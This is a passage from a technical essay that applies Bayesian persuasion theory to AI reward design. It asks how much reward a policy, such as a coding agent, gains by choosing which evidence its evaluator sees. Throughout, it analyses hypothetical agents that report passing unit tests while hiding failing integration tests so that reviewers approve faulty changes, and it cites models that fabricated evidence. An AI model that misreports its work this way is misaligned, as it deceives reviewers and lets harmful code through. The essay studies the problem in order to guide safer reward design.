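One family of preferences can produce three of these four cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a politician who chooses whatever policy she expects to be best for society, and a lobbyist who can commission a study for her. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the truly best policy, with weight α, and a fixed target more extreme than any policy she could choose. His loss is the square of the distance between her choice and his ideal. Apart from terms that no study can change on average, his payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the policy she expects to be best. If α is above one half, he commissions a study that reveals everything. If α is below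 one half, he commissions none, and at one half he is indifferent among all studies. His decision depends on how much his ideal policy changes with the truth, which α measures, and not on how extreme his target is.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, the lobbyist never funds a slanted study, yet industry-funded research often seems to favour the industry. They suggest that in such cases the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyist may be able to distort the results afterwards, or his payoff function may have a different shape from the one in the example.

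A reward that rises with the evaluator's belief doesn't necessarily reward concealment. If p is that belief, then p, √p and p² all rise with it, but only √p, which is concave, rewards concealment. *The Compliance Gap* calls a trained model's text an optimal persuasive signal because the reward correlates with the user's belief that the model complied, and adds that such signals rarely reveal everything. This argument is incomplete because the correlation doesn't determine whether the reward is concave or convex in the belief.

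### How far the curve rises above a straight line

The line joining the two ends of the reward curve also gives a general bound. Write R(p) for the reward curve and let

L(p) = (1 − p)R(0) + pR(1)

be the line through its values at certainty. Full disclosure always leaves the evaluator certain, so it earns L(0.4). Under any other rule the posteriors still average to 0.4, and because L is a straight line, its average over them is still L(0.4). The rule's expected reward therefore differs from that of full disclosure by the average of R(p) − L(p) over the posteriors it produces.

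The *gain over full disclosure* is the persuasion value minus the reward from always revealing the truth. It can't exceed the greatest height of the reward curve above the line, because an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. All four curves in the table run from 0 to 1, so the line is p for each of them.

| Reward | Greatest height above the line | Gain over full disclosure at prior 0.4 |
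|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 |
| √p | 0.25, at p = 0.25 | 0.23 |
| p² | 0 | 0 |
| Pass or fail, bar 0.8 | 0.2, at the bar | 0.1 |
| Pass or fail, bar 0.3 | 0.7, at the bar | 0.6 |

The bound is exact when the prior equals the posterior at which the curve is highest above the line, because the agent can then keep the evaluator at that posterior by showing nothing. At other priors the gain is usually smaller. For a pass-or-fail reward the bound is 1 minus the bar, so the agent can gain the most from lenient evaluators. With a bar of 0.3, the reviewer approves everything unless she sees evidence against it, so the agent can earn the full reward by showing her nothing.

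With more than two states, the line becomes a linear function L. Its value at any belief is the average of the rewards for certainty of each state, weighted by the probabilities in that belief. The proof doesn't change. The result is a special case of the earlier bound from state prices, which Dworczak and Kolotilin call weak duality, because raising L by the reward's greatest height above it gives one valid set of prices.

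Dworczak and Kolotilin also show that full disclosure is best exactly when the curve never rises above L. This condition doesn't depend on the prior, so full disclosure is best either for every prior that gives each state some chance of occurring or for none of them. An analyst who knows the curve can therefore tell whether full disclosure is best without knowing how often the policy's work is good.

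Whether revealing information helps depends on the whole payoff curve, and the curve's bend near the prior can mislead. Kishishita and Tsujita (2026) show this in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* with a model of staff assessment. A firm decides how much to reveal about an employee's potential before she describes a project to her manager. The firm only wants the manager to choose a suitable project. Revealing high potential helps him choose, but it also makes the employee keener on ambitious projects, so her description of this one becomes less credible. As long as the number of distinct things she can credibly say stays fixed, the value of feedback is a constant times the variance of the beliefs it produces, so the firm should reveal everything if the constant is positive and nothing if it is negative. When that number falls as her expected potential rises, the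 firm's payoff curve has upward kinks. In one numerical example, the curve bends downwards around the prior, which on its own would favour silence, but full disclosure does better because it takes beliefs past the kinks on either side.

### Scores on a scale

Suppose a rater's mark is her probability that the work is good, rounded to the nearest mark on a scale with n equal steps between 0 and 1. A five-point scale has four steps, with marks at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Rounding adds at most half a step, or 1/(2n), to her probability, and it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. The model can therefore gain at most 1/(2n) over full disclosure by presenting evidence selectively.

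| Scale | Steps (n) | Bound on the gain | Silence earns | Best rule earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, bar 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Five points | 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.405 |

Full disclosure earns 0.4 on every one of these scales, so on the last three the best rule reaches the bound. On the five-point scale, that rule leaves the rater's belief at 0.375 nine times out of ten and at 0.625 otherwise, just enough for marks of 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. Even by showing nothing, the agent gets four fifths of the available gain, because the rater's 0.4 rounds up to 0.5.

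The bound fails if the rater's marks are out of proportion to her beliefs. A generous rater might move up through the five marks when her probability that the work is good reaches 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6. She gives 0.75 to work at probability 0.3, so her curve rises 0.45 above the line. At prior 0.4 the agent can earn 0.83, more than it could from a pass-or-fail reviewer with a bar of 0.5. If a strict rater always rounds down, her curve never rises above the line, so selective presentation can't beat full disclosure.

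The bound also assumes that the true quality lies on a mark, as it does when work is either good or bad. If quality comes in degrees and the rater rounds her estimate, the bound doubles to 1/n, because rounding can also lower the reward under full disclosure by up to half a step. Suppose 97 percent of essays have a true quality of 0.37 and the rest 0.6. A rater who learns each essay's quality gives 0.25 to nearly all of them, for an average of about 0.26. If she learns nothing, she estimates each essay at 0.377 and gives them all 0.5.

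A rubric with ten yes-or-no items can allow a larger gain than a single score from 0 to 10, because the rater rounds each item separately before adding them up. A single score would limit the gain to 0.05. If each item has a prior of 0.4 and a bar of 0.5, and the policy can show separate evidence for each, it can win 80 percent of the items, compared with 40 percent under full disclosure. That gain of 0.4 is the same as for a single pass-or-fail verdict, however many items the rubric has. An analyst should therefore count the steps in each judgement the rater makes rather than the number of possible totals.

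### When showing something beats showing nothing

The *gain over silence* is the persuasion value minus the reward when the policy shows no evidence, and it depends on different conditions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it is zero at every prior if the reward curve is concave, and positive at every prior strictly between 0 and 1 if the curve is convex and not a straight line. Because many curves are neither concave nor convex, Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a test that doesn't require drawing the curve.

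The test has two parts. First, there must be information the sender would share, meaning a belief that, if he held it privately, he would want the receiver to act on instead of her prior. Without such information he can't gain, because no evidence would lead her to an action he prefers to her default. Second, the receiver's best action at the prior must be better for her than every alternative by some margin, so that a small change in belief doesn't change her choice. If both parts hold, the sender is guaranteed to gain. When the receiver has finitely many actions, the second part holds at almost every prior.

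The coding agent passes the test because it would share the news that a change is correct, and at a belief of 0.4 the reviewer prefers rejecting to approving by 2 units of payoff. The agent can therefore let her belief fall to 0.39 without losing reward, which allows it to raise her belief to 0.8 for about one change in 41. This small gain proves that silence isn't best, and the concave closure shows the largest gain the agent can achieve.

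When the bar is below the prior, the reviewer approves by default, so the agent has no reason to share evidence. Its gain over silence is then zero, although its gain over full disclosure may be very large. The gain over silence can also be positive but tiny, such as 0.025 on the five-point scale. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that it may become arbitrarily small as the number of actions available to the receiver grows.

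### Approval clicks from many raters

A click is the clearest example of a pass-or-fail reward, but the clicks in a training set usually come from many people, who may have different thresholds for clicking. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle a receiver whose preferences the sender doesn't know by averaging the sender's payoff over the receiver's possible preferences at each belief, then using the averaged curve as before. They note that this averaging smooths the curve.

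The averaged curve for clicks is the share of raters whose bar is no higher than p. If bars are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this share equals p, so the reward is linear and selective presentation does not increase it, even though each rater's own curve is a step. If bars are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, the curve is convex, and full disclosure gives the agent the highest expected reward. If all bars lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent can still win approval for two thirds of its changes, compared with 80 percent if every bar were 0.5.

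The smoothing works only while the policy can't tell the raters apart. Suppose that bars are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the policy can infer each rater's bar, say from how she phrases her request. It can then choose a separate rule for each rater. It always gets approval from the 40 percent of raters whose bars are at or below the prior, and it gets approval a fraction 0.4/b of the time from a rater with a higher bar b. Its average reward over all raters is about 0.77, compared with 0.4 if it couldn't tell them apart.

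### Stated probabilities, and a proposal to use curvature on AI

If the rater reports her true belief that the work is good as a probability, and the policy receives that number as its reward, the reward is linear and selective presentation gains nothing. Some gain returns if she never reports a probability below 10 percent or above 90. The reward curve is then flat at both ends and rises up to 0.08 above the line. At prior 0.4, the policy could gain about 0.036 by never making her more than 90 percent sure.

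A designer who wants the policy to volunteer information needs a convex reward curve. In the 2020s, an economist new to AI alignment proposed something like this on an online forum. He summarised the results on concave and convex payoffs and asked whether they could help people learn from an AI system while limiting the risk that it would persuade them of the wrong things. One commenter doubted that Bayesian persuasion was the right framework and argued that designers choose an AI's reward, so they can penalise the system heavily for refusing to say what state the world is in. The commenter saw getting the system to tell the truth as the harder problem, and the theory assumes that it already does.

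The reply is right about truthfulness. Under each of the four curves above, a policy that can lie and be believed gets the maximum reward of 1 by bringing the evaluator's posterior to 1 in every case. Under a linear reward, selective truth gains nothing over full disclosure, while a successful lie gains 0.6. Honest evidence can't raise a rational evaluator's belief on average, so a policy rewarded for moving her belief can gain only through falsehood. This may be part of why the models that Wei, Desai and colleagues rewarded purely for moving a juror's belief fabricated evidence so much more often, though their jurors may not have been rational in this sense.

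The proposed penalty for refusing is harder to apply than the reply suggests. An agent that reports a clean run of its unit tests hasn't refused to answer anything. To penalise it for leaving out the integration tests, the evaluator would have to know that those tests existed and would have given her more information. Designers also choose only part of the reward curve. They write the formula that turns a verdict into a reward, but the evaluator's habits determine how her verdict changes with her belief. If designers collect her verdicts as clicks, the reward changes in steps as her belief changes, whatever formula they use.

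Another comment in the discussion objected that a convex reward might work only in simple, low-stakes settings, or else would have to specify in advance which beliefs people ought to hold. If the evaluator is rational, the reward doesn't have to specify them. Suppose that she states a probability p that the work is good, someone later establishes whether it was, and the policy earns 1 minus the square of her error. Its expected reward at posterior p is 1 − p(1 − p), which is convex. At a prior of 0.4, the policy earns 0.76 by staying silent and 1 by disclosing everything. The same comment warned that an AI system's moves might cause the evaluator to depart from Bayes' rule, and convexity doesn't protect against that. If the reward were p², a policy that could make her certain that faulty work was good would earn the full reward.

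## What to compare the reward with, and when a gain means harm

A persuasion value of 0.5 means little without a baseline for what the coding agent would have earned otherwise. Two natural baselines are the reward for showing nothing and the reward for always revealing the truth, and the choice between them can change whether the reward appears to favor selective presentation at all. To measure how much worse the evaluator's decisions become, an analyst needs a third figure, the *evaluator's loss*, which is her expected payoff under full disclosure minus her expected payoff under the rule that is best for the policy.

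### Three figures for four cases

| Case | Silence earns | Full disclosure earns | Best rule earns | Gain over silence | Gain over full disclosure | Evaluator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, prior 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Coding agent, prior 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Prosecutor, prior 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Squared probability, prior 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

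The two gains are subtractions between the reward columns. The losses come from the evaluator's own payoffs.

At a prior of 0.4, full disclosure lets the reviewer approve only the 400 correct changes in every thousand. Each is worth 1 to her, so her average payoff is 0.4. Under the agent's best rule, she also approves 100 faulty changes, each worth −4 to her. These lower her average payoff by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, to zero.

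At a prior of 0.9, the reviewer is already above her approval threshold of 0.8, so she approves everything if the agent stays silent. The agent earns 1, the highest reward any rule can give. The reviewer's payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, compared with 0.9 under full disclosure, so she again loses 0.4.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. With full disclosure, all her verdicts are just and her average payoff is 1. The prosecutor's investigation leads her to convict 300 innocent people per thousand defendants, which lowers her average payoff to 0.7, a loss of 0.3. With the squared-probability reward, the policy does best by revealing everything, so the evaluator's loss is zero whatever decisions she has to make.

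Each loss is in the units of that evaluator's payoffs, so we can compare the reviewer's 0.4 with the judge's 0.3 only if we first put a faulty merge and a wrongful conviction on the same scale.

### What the gain over silence counts

The gain over silence is the extra reward the policy gets by disclosing everything instead of nothing, plus its gain over full disclosure. For the coding agent at a prior of 0.4, these two parts are 0.4 and 0.1. For the prosecutor they are 0.3 and 0.3, and for the squared-probability reward they are 0.24 and 0.

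The first part of the gain doesn't come from misleading anyone. An agent that proved which of its changes worked, and never got a faulty one approved, would still gain 0.4 over silence. The comparison with silence works even less well for the squared-probability reward, because its whole gain of 0.24 comes from honesty. An analyst who used the gain over silence to measure how exposed a reward is to manipulation would rate a reward lower for encouraging the behaviour its designer wants.

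At a prior of 0.9, the parts are −0.1 and 0.1. The agent would lose a tenth of its reward by telling the truth, because the reviewer would then reject the faulty changes she now approves. A measure of gain over silence misses what the agent gains by staying silent. If the agent improves over a year from 40 percent correct changes to 90 percent, its gain over silence falls from 0.5 to zero, even though the reviewer approves 100 faulty changes per thousand at both dates.

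The gain over silence also disappears when the evaluator is lenient enough to approve by default, as with the bar of 0.3 in the earlier table. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that bringing the receiver's preferences closer to the sender's always raises what the sender can earn, but can lower the sender's gain from persuasion if it changes what the receiver does by default.

Economists reasonably use silence as the baseline, because they want to know whether a sender benefits from communicating at all. Researchers on language models have adopted the same baseline. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) scores a model by how far it improves on the payoff it would get from the listener's initial belief, then uses that improvement as the training reward. The tasks use claims from debate sites and similar collections. For many of these claims, nobody can say what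 the listener would have concluded under full disclosure. The gain over silence is easier to measure because it requires only her stance before and after, but a high score doesn't distinguish a model that informed her well from one that selected its evidence.

Measuring the gain over full disclosure avoids both mistakes. This gain subtracts the reward a fully open policy would have earned, so it is zero for the squared-probability reward and 0.1 for the coding agent at both priors. Unlike the gain over silence, measuring it requires establishing how often the work is really good.

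### Gains and false approvals

Suppose that a pass-or-fail reward is 1 for each approval, and that the evaluator approves all the correct work. Let π be the share of work that is correct, and let φ be the share of all work that is faulty but approved. The average reward is then π + φ. Under full disclosure, the evaluator would approve only the correct work and the average reward would be π, so the gain over full disclosure is φ.

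Under full disclosure, the evaluator approves exactly the correct work, so the policy earns π. Under any other rule that gets all the correct work approved, the policy earns π + φ, where φ is the rate of false approvals. The gain over full disclosure is therefore φ.

The evaluator's loss follows in the same way. If she gains G from a correct approval and loses L from a faulty one, she gets πG under full disclosure and πG − φL under the other rule. Her loss is the difference, φL, which is the rate of false approvals times the loss from each. For the reviewer, this is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 at both priors. For the judge, a wrongful conviction loses her the 1 she would have had from a just verdict, so her loss is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

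The assumption that all correct work is approved always holds at the policy's optimum. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that when an optimal rule leads the receiver to take the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that action is right. If the evaluator rejected a correct change, the agent could move it to the approved group, which would make that group larger and more convincing.

A policy that hasn't found its best rule for showing evidence may cause some correct work to be rejected, and then its reward can fall below the full-disclosure level even though the reviewer is harmed. Suppose an agent shows passing evidence for 300 of its 400 correct changes and for 75 faulty ones. The reviewer approves all 375, since 80 percent of them are correct. The agent's reward is 0.375, less than the 0.4 it would get from full disclosure, but the reviewer loses 0.3 from the false approvals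 and another 0.1 from the correct changes she rejected. In general, the change in reward from full disclosure is the rate of false approvals minus the rate of false rejections, while the reviewer's loss is the sum of the two rates, each weighted by how much that kind of error harms her.

The size of the agent's gain is also a poor measure of the reviewer's loss. When the prior is below the bar, the agent can add faulty changes only until the harm from them, φL, equals πG, the reviewer's gain from the correct ones. Her loss is therefore πG, whatever the value of L. If she lost 9 instead of 4 from each faulty approval, her bar would rise to 0.9 and false approvals would fall from 100 per thousand to about 44, but she would still lose 0.4 overall because each one would do more harm. In both cases the agent's best rule leaves her exactly as well off as if she had rejected everything, so the evidence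 can be worthless to her even when the agent gains only 0.04.

When the prior is above the bar, she approves all the faulty work, so her loss is (1 − π)L, which shrinks as the work improves. With the original payoffs, her loss peaks at 0.8, when the prior is exactly at the bar.

### Where the link breaks

The calculation φL assumes that every false approval causes the same loss. In the earlier example, a minor fault causes a loss of 2 and a severe one a loss of 14, and the agent could gain 0.2 over full disclosure. Multiplying this gain by the average loss per fault, which is 4, gives 0.8. The true loss is 0.4, because the agent can get only a limited number of false approvals and uses them on minor faults.

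When quality varies continuously, the losses can all be small. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a firm that decides how much a consumer can learn about whether its product suits her. She buys if the expected match is at least as good as her outside option. Suppose matches are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the outside option is worth 0.7. With full disclosure, 30 percent of consumers buy, and the average surplus, counting those who don't buy, is 0.045. The firm does best by revealing only whether the match is above 0.4. Then 60 percent buy, and their average match is exactly 0.7. The firm gains 0.3, as much as the prosecutor did, while consumers lose only 0.045, though Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this is their entire surplus.

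With more than two options, the loss may depend on which of several rules with equal reward the policy uses. Dughmi and Xu's stock adviser gains 2/9 over full disclosure. He recommends a stock at random when neither is moderate. The investor's average return under this rule is about 1, compared with about 1.44 under full disclosure, so she loses about 0.44. But when neither stock is moderate, he could reveal the better one without weakening his other recommendations. Her loss would be half as large and his reward would be the same, so he has no incentive to prefer either rule.

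When the reward is a score, the rater may not be making any decision. On the five-point scale, the policy could raise its average score from 0.4 to 0.525 by choosing which evidence the rater sees. If nobody accepts or rejects work based on the rater's belief, this gain of 0.125 doesn't harm any decision, but it still inflates the reward used in training.

The reverse case, harm without any gain, is more worrying. Suppose the reward is the reviewer's stated probability that a change is correct, and she also decides whether to merge it. The reward is linear in that probability, so the gain over full disclosure is zero. But if the agent shows nothing, she rejects every change and loses the 0.4 she would have got from merging the correct ones. A zero gain means the agent has no incentive to hide evidence, but it may still not produce any.

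All of this assumes that reading evidence doesn't reduce the reviewer's payoff. Suppose a complete log settles whether a change is correct, but reading it lowers her payoff by 0.2, while reading a short report doesn't lower it at all. After the short report, she can approve, reject or read the log. If the report leaves her with a probability p that the change is correct, reading the log gives her an expected payoff of p − 0.2, which is better than approving or rejecting when p is between 0.2 and 0.95. The agent must therefore raise p to 0.95, instead of 0.8, to get approval without her reading the log. Its best reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.42, and her payoff rises from zero to about 0.32, even though she never opens the log.

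If full disclosure means reading every log, the evaluator gets only 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Compared with that, her loss from the agent's selection is about −0.12, even though the agent still gains about 0.02. If full disclosure means a short report that reveals the truth, her loss is about 0.08. An analyst therefore has to specify which form of disclosure is available. Kamenica reports a result by Matyskova that a receiver's ability to gather costly evidence after hearing the sender, for example by reading more logs, can never benefit the sender but may leave the receiver better or worse off.

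The evaluator's loss also leaves out harm to anyone else. In *Persuasion and Welfare*, Doval and Smolin (2021) study the people about whom others form beliefs. In one example, an online marketplace tells a seller something about each buyer. 60 percent of buyers tend to put a low value on the good, and the rest a high one. If the seller learns nothing, the low type gets an average surplus of 0.2 and the high type 0.6. If he learns everything, he charges the high type so much that they get no surplus, while the low type gets 0.6. A partial rule that leaves him either 50 or 75 percent sure that he faces a low type gives the low type 0.4 and the high type 0.8, so both do better than when he learns nothing. The seller is the evaluator here, and giving him more information isn't always better for his customers. When a rater approves code that other people will run, an analyst has to include those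 people's payoffs in the rater's.

### Whether anyone has been misled

The reviewer in the first case approves 100 faulty changes per thousand because the agent arranged its evidence so that she would. People disagree about whether this counts as misleading her, but they agree on all the numbers.

One argument that the model's gain does not harm the evaluator is that her beliefs, like the judge's, are calibrated. She also can't be worse off on average than if she had seen nothing, because she could always ignore the evidence and would act on it only if she expected to do at least as well. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in practice, their rationality is probably limited. Cheng and You likewise describe selective revelation as influence "without resorting to deception".

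On average, evidence moves her towards the truth even when the truth is unwelcome to the agent. Whatever the true state is, the average posterior probability she gives it is at least as high as its prior. Doval and Smolin call this truth-drifting and credit the result to Francetich and Kreps. In the reviewer's case, the prior probability of a fault is 0.6. Five sixths of the faulty changes leave her certain of the fault and one sixth leave her at 0.2, so her average posterior for faulty changes is about 0.87.

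The opposing argument is that the agent's rule harms the reviewer on the one sixth of faulty changes she approves. The evidence lowered her probability of a fault in those changes from 0.6 to 0.2, so she approved work she would otherwise have rejected. Doval and Smolin's method of recording welfare separately for each state makes this objection precise. Compared with silence, the agent's rule raises the reviewer's average payoff from 0 to 1 when a change is correct and lowers it from 0 to −0.67 when the change is faulty. The gain and the loss cancel when weighted by the prior. Full disclosure gives her 1 and 0, so it is at least as good as silence in both states. The claim that persuasion never harms a rational evaluator is therefore about her payoff averaged over states, compared with silence.

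Philosophers and economists who define deception signal by signal mostly support the second side, though they choose different baselines. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* discusses Brian Skyrms's definition, under which a sender deceives when he benefits from a signal that makes the true state seem less likely or a false one more likely. Passing evidence for a faulty change meets this definition because it makes the fault seem less likely than before. Silence at a prior of 0.9 doesn't, because it leaves the reviewer's belief unchanged.

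*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) compares a message with the others the sender could have sent. A message is deceptive if another would have left the receiver closer to the truth, meaning that her actual belief is a mixture of the belief she would have had and a completely false one. When the reviewer sees passing evidence for a faulty change, her belief is a mixture of certainty that the change is faulty, which failing evidence would have given her, and certainty that it is correct, with weights of one fifth and four fifths. Sobel notes that this kind of deception can occur even when the receiver's beliefs are fully rational. His definition doesn't use the prior as a baseline, so silence can deceive too. An agent that knows a change is faulty and could have shown a failing test deceives the reviewer by saying nothing, even if her prior was 0.9. The gain over silence therefore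 uses Skyrms's baseline, and the gain over full disclosure uses one close to Sobel's.

Sobel distinguishes deception from both lying and harm. A report of only the unit tests can be true but incomplete, so it need not be a lie. A deceptive report does no damage if the reviewer still rejects the change, as she would if the report left her belief at 0.5. Sobel also gives conditions under which deception must be damaging. *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (2024), UC Irvine's announcement of a later talk by Sobel, describes a corresponding result for a family of definitions of deception. For each definition, there is a class of preferences for which behaviour is deceptive if and only if it harms any player with preferences in that class.

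Some philosophers have resisted this broad usage. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis note that the traditional analysis requires someone to cause a false belief intentionally, which excludes fireflies and butterflies that have merely evolved to mislead. The firefly also raises the reviewer's problem. A predator imitates a mating signal, and once its prey have adapted, they can infer from the signal only that they are facing a mate or a predator, which is true. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether the imitation is still deceptive once the prey have adapted, and objects to a passage in which Fallis and Lewis accept that failing to reveal the whole truth need not count as deception. But in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis treat mimicry as a prototypical case of deception and offer an account of what signals mean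 on which the receiver is misled.

Both usages are defensible if it is clear what each describes. The reviewer's beliefs are accurate across all the changes she sees, but the evidence for particular faulty changes still misleads her about those changes. The gain over full disclosure counts these misleading cases wherever the false-approval identity holds, so "misleading" is a fair word for what the gain measures, as long as it isn't taken to imply a lie or an intention.

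Sobel's definition also assumes that the sender knows the truth when he chooses his message. An agent that ran the integration tests, saw them fail and reported only the unit tests meets that condition, but an agent that never ran them doesn't, because it didn't know they would fail. The reviewer approves the same 100 faulty changes in both cases, with the same gain to the agent and the same loss to her.

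## What the evaluator knows about how the evidence was chosen

The coding agent's largest reward of 0.5 depends on the *commitment* assumption, which is that the evaluator knows the policy's rule for presenting evidence and the policy can't depart from that rule in a particular case. Here, the rule is to show passing evidence for every correct change and for one faulty change in six. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor was committed because he had a duty to report every result, but a model in training has no such duty.

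The agent could also gain by breaking its rule, which requires it to show failing evidence for five of every six faulty changes. It would earn 1 instead of 0 for each of those changes if it showed passing evidence and the reviewer still trusted that evidence. The agent's best reward ranges from 0 to 1 across the rows below, even though the quality of the work and the reviewer's payoffs are the same in every row.

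| What the reviewer faces | Agent's best reward | Reviewer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A binding rule that she knows | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proof that the agent may show or withhold | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Claims that she can't check | 0 | 0 |
| Passing reports that she wrongly takes as proof | 1 | −2 |

### Evidence that the reviewer can check

Suppose the agent knows whether each change is correct, can prove that the correct ones are, and decides case by case what to show. It will provide proof for every correct change, because proof wins approval. The reviewer therefore infers that any change without proof is faulty and rejects it. The agent earns 0.4, the same as under full disclosure.

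Economists call this *unravelling*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the steps for firms of many qualities. The firm with the best news discloses it, so silence means that a firm doesn't have the best news. The firm with the second-best news then gains by disclosing too, and so on down the line. (The post's own subject is an exception, in which a firm is unsure what its audience prefers.)

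Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who can leave facts out but can't misstate them, and he credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman. The buyer purchases more the better she expects the product to be. Since the salesman can always disclose everything, any report he chooses must leave her expectations at least as high as full disclosure would. But her expectations have the same average whether she learns all the facts or only what he reports, so they must be equal in every case, which means he conceals nothing that matters to her.

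The proof requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Suppose that 90 percent of changes are correct, and that the agent has conclusive test results for only half of its changes, whether or not they are correct. Silence may now mean that the agent has no results. Even if it shows every passing result it has, a change with no reported result is correct with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.1), or about 0.82. The reviewer approves such changes, so the agent can hide every failure. She would reject them only if she knew that the agent had results for more than five changes in nine.

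Unravelling also fails when the reviewer can't read everything. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman may show her the most favourable ones, while she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst she has seen. Suppose that a correct change passes all ten of its tests and a faulty one passes each with probability one half. If the reviewer picks three results at random and all are passes, the change is correct with probability 0.84. If the agent picks them, it can find three passes for 95 percent of faulty changes, so the probability is only 0.41. The reviewer then rejects every change, and the agent gets no reward even for its correct work. If she mistook the agent's selection for a random one, she would approve 97 percent of its changes.

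A pass-or-fail reward creates a further exception. The earlier unit tests miss one faulty change in six, while the integration tests catch every fault. If the reviewer approves whenever the unit tests pass, an agent with a correct change gains nothing by adding the integration results, so leaving them out isn't evidence of a fault. Milgrom's salesman, by contrast, always gains by showing better news, because the buyer then purchases more. The agent therefore earns 0.5 without any commitment. If the reviewer insists on the integration results, the agent's reward falls back to 0.4. Either arrangement can last, since neither party gains by changing its behaviour alone.

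The agent might instead gather evidence in secret, hoping to profit because the evaluator doesn't know what it has found. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies a sender who learns covertly and has limited ability to misreport. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender has discovered.

Even a fully sceptical evaluator can't extract more than the available evidence can prove. In *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, Wu (2022) describes a job applicant whose degree proves he is skilled, but not whether his skill is in finance or accounting. Half of all applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. The applicant values a finance job at 2, an accounting job at 1 and rejection at 0, and the firm would rather reject him than risk a bad match. With commitment, his average payoff could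 be 1.125. If he could prove his exact profession, full disclosure would give him 0.75. With only the degree and his own word, he can get at most 0.5, because the firm allows for accountants who claim to be analysts.

### Claims that the reviewer can't check

If the agent can't prove its test results, it can only write "all tests pass" or "some tests fail". Economists call such statements *cheap talk* because the agent can make either one without penalty and the reviewer can't check them. Since the agent earns 1 per approval whether or not the change works, it would always write whichever statement wins more approvals. The reviewer knows this, so she ignores both statements and rejects every change.

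*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives a geometric method for finding the sender's best reward from cheap talk when the sender cares only about what the receiver does and not about the true state. Every message the sender uses must then earn the same reward, because the sender would drop any that earned less. On a graph of the reward curve, a sender who can commit can join points with any straight line, but cheap talk allows only horizontal lines.

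The best reward from cheap talk is therefore the height, at the prior, of the reward curve's *quasiconcave envelope*. A quasiconcave curve has no valleys: between any two of its points, it never drops below the lower one. The envelope is the lowest such curve that lies on or above the reward curve, like the surface formed by filling each valley with water up to the lower of its two banks.

The coding agent's reward curve is a single upward step, so its envelope is the curve itself, and its height at 0.4 is 0. This also follows directly from the reviewer's posteriors. They average to 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.4 or lower, and the message that produces it earns nothing. Every other message in use must earn the same.

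For any reward that never falls as the evaluator's belief rises, the same argument shows that uncheckable claims earn exactly what silence earns. This changes the comparison between the four reward curves from earlier:

| Reward at posterior p | Binding, known rule | Proof, shown or withheld case by case | Uncheckable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| √p | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
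| p² | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 1 if p is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |

Under the square-root reward, the agent gets the highest average reward by committing to reveal nothing. If it has proof and can't make that commitment, it shows the proof for each correct change, and its average reward falls from 0.63 to 0.40. Under the squared reward, the agent does best by revealing everything, but its claims don't raise its reward if the reviewer can't tell true ones from false ones.

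Cheap talk can earn more than silence when the reward curve has a valley. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank earns 2 if he passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first and 0 if he passes neither. He will pass a reform only if it is at least 75 percent likely to be good. Silence earns 0 and commitment earns about 1.67. Cheap talk earns 1, because the think tank recommends the second reform so often that the lawmaker is only just willing to pass it, and he does so half the times it is recommended. Each recommendation then earns 1 on average, so the think tank has no reason to prefer one over the other.

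A coding agent can do even better. Suppose it submits two versions of a change, exactly one of which works, and earns a reward of 1 if the reviewer merges either. It gains nothing by lying about which one works, so the reviewer can believe it and merge the version it names, and the agent earns the full reward.

### When the persuasion value is an upper bound

No reward in the second table exceeds the reward under a binding rule. Kamenica and Lin (2025) state in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that this upper bound applies to the sender's equilibrium payoff under any communication protocol. In an equilibrium, each party does the best it can given what the other does, and the evaluator correctly understands how the policy reports.

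The earlier proof that no rule beats the concave closure assumes only that the evaluator's posteriors average to the prior and that she gives her best verdict at each posterior. Both conditions hold in any equilibrium, with or without commitment, so the bound also applies to a policy that argues, withholds evidence or makes claims it can't prove.

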